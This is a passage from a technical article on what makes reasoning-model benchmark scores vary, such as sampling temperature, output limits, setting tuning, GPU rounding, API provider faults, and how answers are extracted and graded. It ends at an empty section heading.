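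Chance accounts for much of these differences. For DeepSeek's 1.5B model, an average of ten AIME runs has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically differ by about 6 points (3.2 standard deviations) even if the setting had no effect. The gaps of 15 and 8 points are also the largest among nine models. By chance alone, the largest of nine such gaps would be about 8 points, so the top-p result is not evidence of a real effect.

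The 15-point gap for temperature is harder to explain by chance, but the greedy setting complicates the calculation. Ten greedy runs differ only through rounding in the hardware, so their average can be almost as noisy as a single run. For the same reason, the 64 runs at temperature 0 that Hochlehnert and colleagues list for two published models, s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, may be little more informative than one run. If the greedy score is as noisy as one ordinary run, chance could produce a largest gap of about 14 points. This noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the top-p sweep also starts from a practically greedy setting and its gaps were smaller.

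Higher temperatures tended to give higher scores on all three tests, which is better evidence of a real effect. Loops at low temperatures would produce this pattern, and the nine models include DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models, which loop in about three quarters and half of their greedy responses, respectively.

Within the range of temperatures that developers usually recommend, there is little sign of an effect. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) gives these scores for one model:

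| Temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75.28 | 69.44 | 68.33 |
| 0.8 | 74.17 | 67.78 | 68.61 |
| 1.0 | 73.89 | 71.94 | 71.94 |
| 1.2 | 74.72 | 71.67 | 70.28 |

All twelve scores are multiples of 1/360, which is consistent with twelve runs of thirty questions. With that many runs, the best and worst of four equally good temperatures would typically differ by about 3 points by chance. The actual gaps on the three exams are 1.4, 4.2 and 3.6 points, and the best temperature for AIME 2024 is among the worse ones for the other two exams.

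Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran a much more precise test in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They drew 1,024 answers per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to reduce sampling noise on AIME to about 0.2 points. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy (pass@1) was "nearly identical" across temperatures on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and two other tests. The model evidently answered without its long-reasoning mode, so the result doesn't rule out that temperature affects scores through loops in long responses.

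A model's average score can stay nearly flat as temperature changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three tests, one of them MATH-500. On almost all the questions that a model got right at temperature 0, its accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose. On the others, accuracy rose up to some best temperature and then fell, and for many of the easier ones, a little randomness was enough for the model to avoid its wrong greedy answer.

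Temperature can matter far more when a model is compressed. Athmaram and colleagues found that the full-precision Qwen3-4B scored about the same at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, while the version with three bits per weight was very sensitive to temperature. Compression sometimes changes which token has the highest score. If it swapped the scores of "so" and "wait" in the example above, the original model's top token would have a 3% chance at temperature 0.3 and 25% at 1.0, before top-p is applied. In such cases, a higher temperature lets the compressed model pick the original model's top token more often.

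### Reasoning effort

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models offer low, medium and high effort. The models learned in training to write more or less working depending on the setting, so it changes the content of the response as well as its length. Unlike temperature, it doesn't enter the softmax formula.

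Wu and colleagues' results suggest how much generation settings can affect the number of problems a model solves. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once across all temperatures. With thinking mode on and a limit of 96,000 tokens, it solved 27, although it had only 128 attempts at each temperature instead of 1,024.

The effort setting can also change which temperature works best. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models, and the other models did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning. But gpt-oss-20b at medium effort improved as the temperature rose. The researchers therefore used temperature 0 for models that don't reason and the default, usually around 1, for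 those that do.

"Reasoning effort" sometimes refers to the number of reasoning tokens in a finished response rather than to a generation setting. For an AIME chart, Artola Velasco and colleagues grouped responses by this number and called each group a level of effort. Scores for such groups don't show how raising the setting would change a model's score, because models also write more when a problem is hard for them.

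### Responses that hit the output limit

Because a response that the harness cuts off usually counts as wrong, the cost of an output limit is roughly

points lost = share of responses cut off × share of those that would have been right

If an output token limit cuts off 20% of responses and 30% of those would have been correct, the score falls by 6 points. A limit of 32,768 tokens would hardly affect a model that averages 10,700 tokens per AIME question, but it would cut off many responses from one that averages 37,300.

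Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the output length limit for several models and found that accuracy fell, sometimes steeply. They also found that longer responses were more often wrong, even among those that finished well before the limit. The share of responses cut off therefore overstates the accuracy lost to the limit, since many of them, such as those stuck in a loop, would have been wrong anyway.

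Gkountouras and colleagues checked whether the output limit had affected their comparison of training methods. Their main evaluations allowed only 4,608 tokens, and they repeated the AMC 2023 evaluation, which has 83 problems, with a limit of 3,072 tokens. TTRL trains a model to agree with its own majority answers, while GRPO here rewards answers that match the answer key. Results are avg@32 scores or percentage points.

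| Method | 4,608 tokens | 3,072 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.0 | 57.3 | 8.7 |
| TTRL | 70.3 | 61.5 | 8.8 |
| CANON | 76.5 | 69.2 | 7.3 |
| GRPO (180 steps) | 79.6 | 74.9 | 4.7 |

The shorter limit lowered every score but didn't change the order of the methods, so a reader could use either column to rank them. But comparing CANON's 69.2 with another paper's score at a 4,608-token limit would be misleading.

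GRPO's lead over CANON also grew from 3.1 points to 5.7, probably more than the noise in these averages would produce. GRPO was trained with a 3,072-token limit and may have learned to finish within that limit, while CANON was trained with a limit of 4,608. TTRL was also trained with a 3,072-token limit but lost as many points as the untrained model, perhaps because its training was shorter.

Evaluators can also leave truncated responses out of the score. Artola Velasco and colleagues included only responses of at most 2,048 tokens in the same AIME chart. A model that finishes ten of thirty problems within the limit and gets eight right scores 80% if the evaluator drops the other twenty, and 27% if the evaluator counts them as wrong. The higher figure measures accuracy only on the problems the model finished within the limit, which are mostly the easy ones.

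### Common, recommended or tuned settings

Researchers disagree about how to fairly compare models that work best with different settings. The simplest policy is to use the same settings for every model. This rules out different settings as an explanation for a difference in scores, and an evaluator can't help a favored model by adjusting its temperature. The policy works well for closely related models, such as the many models researchers trained from DeepSeek's 1.5B model and tested at its temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95.

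The same setting can affect unrelated models very differently. Greedy decoding would hurt DeepSeek's 1.5B model, which has a loop rate of 76%, much more than QwQ-32B. A shared output limit favors models that write less, though a buyer with a fixed budget may want to measure that.

Testing each model with its developer's recommended settings avoids settings the model handles badly. It also tests the model roughly as its users run it, and an independent evaluator doesn't have to choose settings after seeing scores. However, the developer may have chosen those settings by looking at AIME scores, and they can be wrong for a modified version of the model.

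Qwen recommends the same temperature and top-p for its 4-bit models as for its full-precision ones, and others copy these settings for 3-bit versions. Qwen also recommends a penalty on repeated tokens for its compressed models. In Athmaram and colleagues' tests, adding this penalty raised the 3-bit Qwen3-4B's MATH score from 23.7% to 33.8%, while a temperature of 1.01 with top-p switched off gave 51.0%. The improvement remained large (from 9.5% to 36.7%) when every response that reached the output limit counted as wrong, so a comparison at the recommended settings would greatly understate what this model can do.

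Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. Tuning each model lets researchers compare models at their best and prevents a new method from winning only because the baseline had poor settings. Using the same settings on every test also limits how closely they can fit the noise in any one test.

Their advice doesn't specify which questions to use for tuning, which matters a great deal on a thirty-question exam. Picking the best of several settings inflates a score just as picking the best of several runs does. With eleven equally good settings and ten AIME runs for each, the best average will be about 3 points too high. If only the new method is tuned this way, it will lead the baseline by about that much even if the two are equally good.

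*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* varied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Changing the penalty from 1.00 (off) to 1.02 raised the AIME 2024 score from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 71.9% to 68.6%. A researcher who tuned the penalty only on AIME 2024 could report a four-point gain that is probably noise.

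*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from even smaller differences that moderate temperatures work best, and suggests that some randomness helps. Its experiment produced 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, so the moderate temperatures beat greedy decoding by only one answer.

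Tuning on separate questions avoids the problem. Gkountouras and colleagues chose their training settings on problems from another collection, OmniMath, and evaluated every model at the same temperature and top-p. Another option is to recalculate the scores without the questions used for tuning. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a paper on inferring programs from examples, selected a prompt and temperature for each model using 100 problems from its own test. Recalculating the results on the other 985 problems changed no score by more than 0.7 points, so the overlap had little effect.

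AIME has too few questions to split this way, but evaluators can tune on earlier exams. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Athmaram and colleagues needed about 7,800 graded responses and 170 million tokens to tune one compressed model on 200 MATH questions, and they point out that the work has to be repeated for every model and task. Their alternative needs no answer key. It picks the temperature and top-p that bring the compressed model's token probabilities closest to the original model's, and it chose nearly the same temperature as tuning on graded responses did. This method only works when there is an original model to match. For other models, a fair comparison requires giving the baseline as many trials on the tuning questions as the new method gets.

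## Hardware, inference software and API providers

Two evaluators can use the same question file, prompt, generation settings and seed and still get different answers from the same model. When they run the model on their own machines, the answers usually differ because of rounding. If they use a company's API, the server can also reject requests or cut answers short.

### Rounding and the order of addition

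Evaluators commonly run open models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, so the computer rounds every result in that range to the nearest multiple.

This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

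- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In the 32-bit format FP32, the steps between neighboring numbers are about 65,000 times smaller, and both orders give the same result here. Order can still change results in FP32, but by much less.

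A language model computes its token scores from long sums. A GPU, the chip that usually runs these models, splits each sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size and order of the blocks depend on the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. Another type of GPU may split the sum differently. If several GPUs share one model, each computes part of a sum, which changes the order of addition again.

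These tiny differences affect the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding produced "know" on the first configuration and "have" on the second. A model chooses each token based on the text so far, so one different word can lead to a different solution.

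Such near-ties come up early in long answers. When Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek's 7B model on AIME 2024 in BF16, the responses to every problem differed between configurations, diverging after 46 tokens on average.

### Greedy decoding on different machines

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published at NeurIPS, tested four models on all twelve combinations of GPU type (A100 or L40S), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows standard deviations across these combinations under greedy decoding. FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 has smaller rounding errors.

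| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 (points) | AIME 2024, FP16 (points) | AIME 2024, FP32 (points) | MATH-500, BF16 (points) | Response length on AIME 2024, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 119 |

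The paper's abstract describes the largest effects as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so two configurations can differ by much more.

The two DeepSeek models write long reasoning, so rounding has more chances to change the answer. Repetition loops probably explain much of the variation in output length. The Qwen-based 7B model loops in about half of its greedy responses to AIME problems, so a rounding difference may determine whether it finishes or repeats itself up to the output limit of 32,768 tokens. The other two models had a limit of 2,048 tokens. They also solve only about 11% and 4% of AIME problems when sampled, so their scores have less room to vary.

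Yuan and colleagues also found that token probabilities varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs, and usually more at smaller batch sizes. Using four GPUs instead of two increased the variation on L40S GPUs, but not consistently on A100s. These differences produced no clear pattern in accuracy, so an evaluator can't correct a score for the hardware used.

### The same machines with sampling

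Rounding matters much less for a score averaged over many sampled runs. The next table gives AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek's 7B model on the six A100 configurations. The averages are from 64 runs at temperature 0.7.

| Setting | 2 GPUs, batch 8 | 2 GPUs, batch 16 | 2 GPUs, batch 32 | 4 GPUs, batch 8 | 4 GPUs, batch 16 | 4 GPUs, batch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy run, BF16 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
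| One greedy run, FP32 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| avg@64, BF16 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.1 |
| avg@64, FP32 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 55.6 |

The greedy BF16 scores span 16.7 points, or five questions, while the 64-run BF16 averages stay within a point of each other. By chance alone, averages of 64 runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The observed standard deviations are 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so the hardware adds no visible variation beyond chance.

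Yuan and colleagues instead describe limited precision as an additional source of variance and warn that evaluators using BF16 may need substantially more runs. Their evidence is stronger for 16-run averages, where the standard deviation across configurations was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. But independent sampling would give about 1.6, and a standard deviation estimated from six values is very rough.

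A simpler explanation is that a rounding difference acts like a new seed. The model produces a different chain of reasoning, which is about as likely to reach the right answer as the original. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers, but averaging many runs already accounts for this variation.

If so, BF16 shouldn't consistently raise or lower scores, and in these experiments it didn't. Averaged over the six configurations, the 7B model scored 54.9% in BF16 and 54.4% in FP32. The Llama-based DeepSeek model scored 1.2 points lower in BF16 on AIME 2024 but 1.0 point higher on MATH-500.

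*Evaluation is All You Need* found a similarly small effect from splitting a model across GPUs. The paper compared one GPU with two for DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, using 64 runs on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Every score changed by less than 2 points, and the changes had no consistent direction. Two-thirds of the changes exceeded the paper's noise baseline, which is too low, as noted earlier. Splitting a model can affect scores indirectly, because it frees memory on each GPU and so allows a higher output limit.

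### Making the output repeatable

Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs where computing power allows, and reporting the average score, average response length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. In FP32, only 2% or 6% (the paper gives both figures) of the 7B model's MATH-500 responses differed between configurations, compared with nearly all of them in BF16.

FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. LayerCast is a compromise that stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the 7B model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in all six A100 configurations, and either 86.6% or 86.8% on MATH-500.

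The same request can get a different answer a minute later, mainly because the load on the server varies. Other users' requests change the batch size, which changes how the GPU splits its sums. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave this explanation in September 2025. Many engineers had blamed parallel threads, which can finish in a random order and so add their results in a random order, but the lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says a model's calculations usually contain no additions of that kind.

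To fix this, the lab splits every sum the same way regardless of batch size. It rewrote the three operations in which the split matters: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) and normalization (which rescales intermediate values). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Zhu, 2025), a summary of the work, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with the standard operations and only one with the new ones. LMSYS has since built on these changes in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

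The new operations still round, but in the same way every time, so results are repeatable on a given machine. Another type of GPU could still add numbers in a different order. FP32 makes the rounding errors much smaller, so results usually agree across GPU types too.

A repeatable score can still be a poor estimate of how well a model performs. The 7B model's greedy FP32 score is always 43.3%, yet its sampled average in FP32 is 11 points higher. Loops in greedy decoding probably account for much of that gap, and more precise arithmetic doesn't remove them. Repeatability is more useful for finding bugs, or for checking that a change to the model caused a change in score.

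### The same model on different clusters

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on five computing clusters and found larger differences between machines, even after averaging. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek's 7B model.

Chance could produce gaps of this size. An average of ten AIME runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points for these models, so the best and worst of five such averages would typically differ by 4 to 5 points. Across nine models, the largest such gap would be around 7 points.

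The researchers then tried to remove the variation in three stages. First, they ran the same software container on A100 GPUs in their own cluster and at Runpod, a GPU rental company. Next, they switched on PyTorch's deterministic mode, fixed the GPU's random seeds and compared A100s with the newer H100s. Finally, they updated all the software and repeated evaluations on a single A100 cluster.

The first two stages produced these AIME 2024 scores, with the standard deviation between runs after each ±. The last two columns are based on an assumed ten runs per score, the paper's usual number for AIME.

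| Model | First platform | Second platform | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.3 ± 3.8 (own A100s) | 11.3 ± 3.6 (Runpod A100s) | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 53.0 ± 4.6 (A100s) | 57.1 ± 5.2 (H100s) | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The gaps are between averages, so they should be compared with the standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues instead point out that the first gap exceeds the standard deviation, which describes single runs. Against the standard error, that gap looks more convincing, because two equally good platforms would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time. They would differ by at least as much as the second gap about 8% of the time.

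However, picking the clearest example from many models makes a chance result more likely. If the researchers compared twenty models this way, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one gap as convincing as the first.

The number of runs is also uncertain. Ten runs of AIME give 300 answers, and 57.1% of 300 isn't a whole number, so at least the H100 score must come from a different number of runs. Thirty runs would fit all four scores, and the gaps would then be 4.2 and 3.2 standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance.

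In the third stage, Bespoke-Stratos-7B scored between 19.3% and 23.0% in repeated evaluations on the same cluster. If each evaluation averaged ten runs, and single runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, five evaluations would typically cover a range of 3.7 points, the same as the observed range. The researchers had controlled the seeds, so the result shows that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee a fixed score, but not that the hardware adds variation beyond ordinary sampling noise.

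Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that differences of 2 to 5 points persist even under strict controls, and call this noise irreducible. That is too pessimistic for the third stage, since more runs would probably shrink the range. The first gap, four points between identical GPUs, is harder to explain if it is real. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest causes such as memory allocation and the order of addition, but Yuan and colleagues' results indicate that rounding hardly changes a model's average. An undetected difference in setup is a more likely cause.

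### API providers

Many open models are too large for evaluators to run themselves, so evaluators pay to query them through a hosting company's API. Epoch AI considers the choice of API provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models.

It tested this on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss-120B at all three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 Instruct. Only the provider changed, and each score was an average of four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts. Some of that is chance, since two four-run averages can easily differ by 2 points. But Epoch AI also found specific faults that lower scores:

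| Fault | Providers affected |
|---|---|
| Refused requests because of rate limits | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Returned empty or cut-off responses below the output limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
| Had a lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Cerebras and one other |
| Did not receive the correct reasoning effort | Amazon Bedrock (through OpenRouter) |

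OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, didn't pass the effort setting on correctly, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same on Amazon Bedrock at low, medium and high effort. A reader could easily have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

Some responses also timed out after ten minutes, and a few got stuck in loops. Epoch AI excluded providers whose stated output limits were too low for a model. For example, gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, which Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras didn't allow.

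These faults push scores in one direction, unlike rounding, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove them. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, so a request that kept failing lowered the score just as a cut-off response does.

Epoch AI uses a different rule on its public benchmarking hub, where it makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score, except in "pathological cases". Both rules make sense, because the provider test measured how well each service works, while the hub is meant to show what the model can do. But a model can score lower in the provider test than on the hub even if every answer it gives is the same.

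Providers had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3 model. Epoch AI notes that new releases often have bugs that providers fix later, so these bugs are most likely to lower scores published in a model's first weeks, when interest is greatest.

Artificial Analysis also found differences between providers on AIME 2025 when it ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort 32 times with each one. Sampling noise should change an average over 32 runs by only about a point. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, calls some of the differences surprising.

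The interface a program uses to connect to a model can also affect scores, at least on tasks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one introduced by OpenAI. AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond normally need only one request per question, so the interface has fewer chances to affect the result.

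Evaluators can check a provider by trying to reproduce a known score or by comparing its results with those from the developer's own API, but the developer's API often has weaker data protection, which matters when the test questions are secret. Evaluators can also test whether a provider has compressed a model, but this requires a correct local copy, knowledge of the provider's software and access to settings such as the seed, which not every provider offers.

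## Extracting and grading the final answer

Evaluators use different rules to extract and grade the final answer, so one can mark a response right that another marks wrong.

### Finding the answer in the response

A common rule on math tests is to take the contents of the last \boxed{} in the response. The program has to match each opening brace with its own closing brace, because a pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts "\frac{1" from \boxed{\frac{1}{2}}. A model may also box a tentative answer during its working and then run out of tokens, in which case the rule grades the tentative answer. The procedure in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes only an answer that comes after the reasoning, so a tentative answer gets no credit.

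Other prompts ask for a last line such as "Answer: C", and the harness searches for that line. A model that writes "So it must be C" instead gets no credit. A cascade avoids this by trying several patterns in order. For AIME, Zhu and colleagues look first for a box, then for answer tags, the words "the answer is", four hash signs, or text formatted as math. Each extra pattern recovers some answers, but the looser ones can pick up the wrong text. If a model solves the problem about Aya's walk and ends with "204 minutes, or 3 hours 24 minutes", a rule that falls back on the last number extracts 24 instead of 204.

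A second language model can extract the answer instead. It handles unusual wording better, but it costs more to run and can misread a response. It can even solve the problem itself and replace a wrong answer with the correct one.

### Comparing the answer with the key

Exact string matching accepts an answer only if it matches the answer key character for character. It rarely credits a wrong answer, but it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different.

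Symbolic graders compare the mathematical meaning. A widely used one is Math-Verify, an open-source program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The examples in Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) show how it works:

1. It finds an expression in the response, whether in a box, in a formula or in a plain sentence such as "So it's \frac{1}{9}".
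2. It converts the expression into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. For example, (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) becomes a union of two open intervals, and 100% becomes the number 1.
3. It compares this object with the one it gets from the key. It allows for rounding, so 1/3 matches 0.333333, and it evaluates expressions numerically, so 7√(1/2) matches 7√0.5. It also matches k = 1 with 1, and {1} ∪ {1, 4} with {1, 4}.

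The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* warns that Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Converting the answer key can also change the expression it contains.

A third option is to ask a language model whether the answer and the key agree. The judge prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes the problem, the key and the final answer, but not the reasoning. The judge is told to accept 0.5 for 1/2, 32/3 for 10 2/3, and factored forms of the same expression, but to be strict about values and signs.

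This table applies the three methods to answers that the harness has already extracted.

| Test | Key | Answer | Exact string | Symbolic | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1/2 | 0.5 | reject | accept | accept |
| MATH-500 | {1, 4} | {4, 1} | reject | accept | accept |
| MATH-500 | (−3, ∞) | [−3, ∞) | reject | reject | should reject |
| AIME | 033 | 33 | reject | accept | accept |
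| AIME | 116 | 1/115 | reject | reject | might accept |

The interval [−3, ∞) is wrong because it includes −3, but a judge could miss the bracket. The leading zero in 033 comes from the AIME answer sheet, where contestants fill in three digits. The last row uses the problem about Jen's lottery, which asks for the sum of the probability's numerator and denominator. A model that boxes 1/115 has found the probability but hasn't answered the question, though a judge that sees the problem may still mark it correct.

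Models don't always answer GPQA-Diamond questions with a single letter, even though the key is one, so grading is harder than it looks. Suppose a question asks how many signals a compound gives in a spectrum, option B is 4, and the correct option, C, is 6. A model might reply "6" instead of "C".

| End of the reply | Letter in a box | First letter mentioned | Last letter mentioned | Model as judge |
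|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The compound gives 6 signals." | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| "B is tempting, but the answer is C." | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| "The answer is C, not B." | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| "C if the ring is flat, otherwise B." | reject | accept | reject | should reject |

The first three replies are right, and each letter rule rejects at least two of them. The last reply gives no definite answer, yet the first-letter rule gives it full credit. Zhu and colleagues first try to match the letter alone, then prefixes such as "B:", then phrases such as "option B", and finally the text of the correct option. That last step requires an exact match, so it would accept a bare "6" but not the sentence in the first row.

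A loose pattern can match the word "A" at the start of a sentence and extract it as the answer. If the evaluator has also kept the answer options in GPQA's original file order, in which A is always correct, every one of these errors raises the score.

### How often graders are wrong

A grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. If a is the model's true accuracy, r the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

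measured score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

Most measurements of r and w come from research on reinforcement learning, where the same graders decide which responses to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 such studies. In one of them, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With those rates, two models that truly solve 40% and 80% of the problems would get these scores:

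| Grader | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| Rule-based | 35.8 | 71.7 | 35.8 |
| Language model | 53.7 | 73.8 | 20.1 |

The language model grader raises the weaker model's score and lowers the stronger model's, which halves the gap between them. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − w, where r is the fraction of right answers the grader rejects and w is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts, provided these rates are the same for both models.

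Those rates don't apply to every grader on MATH-500. If a grader rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, no model could score above 89.6%. But DeepSeek's 7B model averaged 94.1% when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it with LightEval's grader.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based and model-based graders. As Gupta and Joshi summarize its results, at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based graders accepted were correct, but these graders accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers as models got stronger, which would hide part of a real improvement. Model-based graders were more accurate on a fixed set of responses but easier to fool.

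Language models used as judges can accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the response was only a single symbol, such as a colon, or an opening phrase, such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%. An evaluator who uses a judge should therefore check how it grades responses that break off early.

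xVerify, a model trained to judge answers, classifies them far more accurately than Math-Verify, according to the same survey. But using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the training reward improved the resulting model by only 0.8 points.

For rule-based graders, the configuration can matter as much as the choice of program. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Gupta and Joshi tested four configurations on 31,266 pairs of provably equal expressions and reported acceptance rates from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of one library, evidently Math-Verify from their labels "mv-expr" and "mv-latex", disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Since every pair is equal, one of the two was wrong each time they disagreed. By contrast, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* found only trivial differences between versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0 of Math-Verify.

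These figures show that "graded with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description. They don't mean that changing the configuration would halve a MATH-500 score, because the pairs deliberately include awkward forms. The audit also found that one grader wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more, probably because it allows a relative error of one in ten thousand. This can't affect AIME, where answers stop at 999, but MATH-500 has no such limit.

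A grader sometimes disagrees with a test's labels because of problems in the test itself. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a manual review of 80 such disagreements. Besides true grader errors, the reviewers' categories included vague reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and mistakes in the labels.

More runs don't reduce grading errors the way they reduce sampling noise. If a parser can't read the interval that answers a MATH-500 problem, the model gets no credit for that problem in any run. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures on eight responses to the same question, though they note that question difficulty may explain part of it.

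### The re-scored Open LLM Leaderboard

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and re-scored all 3,751 models. The change affected MATH-Hard, which contains the 1,324 hardest test problems from the same dataset as MATH-500.

The old grader looked for "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." at the end of each response, and the prompt contained five solved examples with this ending. If a response ended differently, the grader usually found no answer and marked the response wrong. Even when the model followed the format, the parser failed on intervals, matrices and percent signs. It also parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. If it parsed the answer key the same way, it would have accepted any other equation ending in "= 0".

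Grading with Math-Verify credited models with 61 more correct answers on average, raising their scores by 4.66 points. Average gains were larger in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices, and some models gained nearly 90 points in one of these subjects. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually box their answers, which the old grader couldn't parse.

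Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking. Many models rose 200 places or more in the overall leaderboard, which averages several tests, but the top four kept their positions.

A change that large mostly reflects the old grader's limitations. A harness that already reads boxes and LaTeX would gain much less from switching to Math-Verify. Still, Gupta and Joshi cite the paper on Tülu 3, a family of open models, for a shift of up to 10 points on MATH from answer extraction alone.

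One score on the leaderboard also changed because of grading alone. In *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, MaziyarPanahi pointed out that the site gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 31% on MATH-Hard, while the stored details showed a much lower score. The maintainers explained that they had fixed a parsing problem and recalculated the score from the same responses. Because the responses were the same, sampling, prompts and hardware cannot explain any of the difference.

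### Two harnesses on AIME 2024

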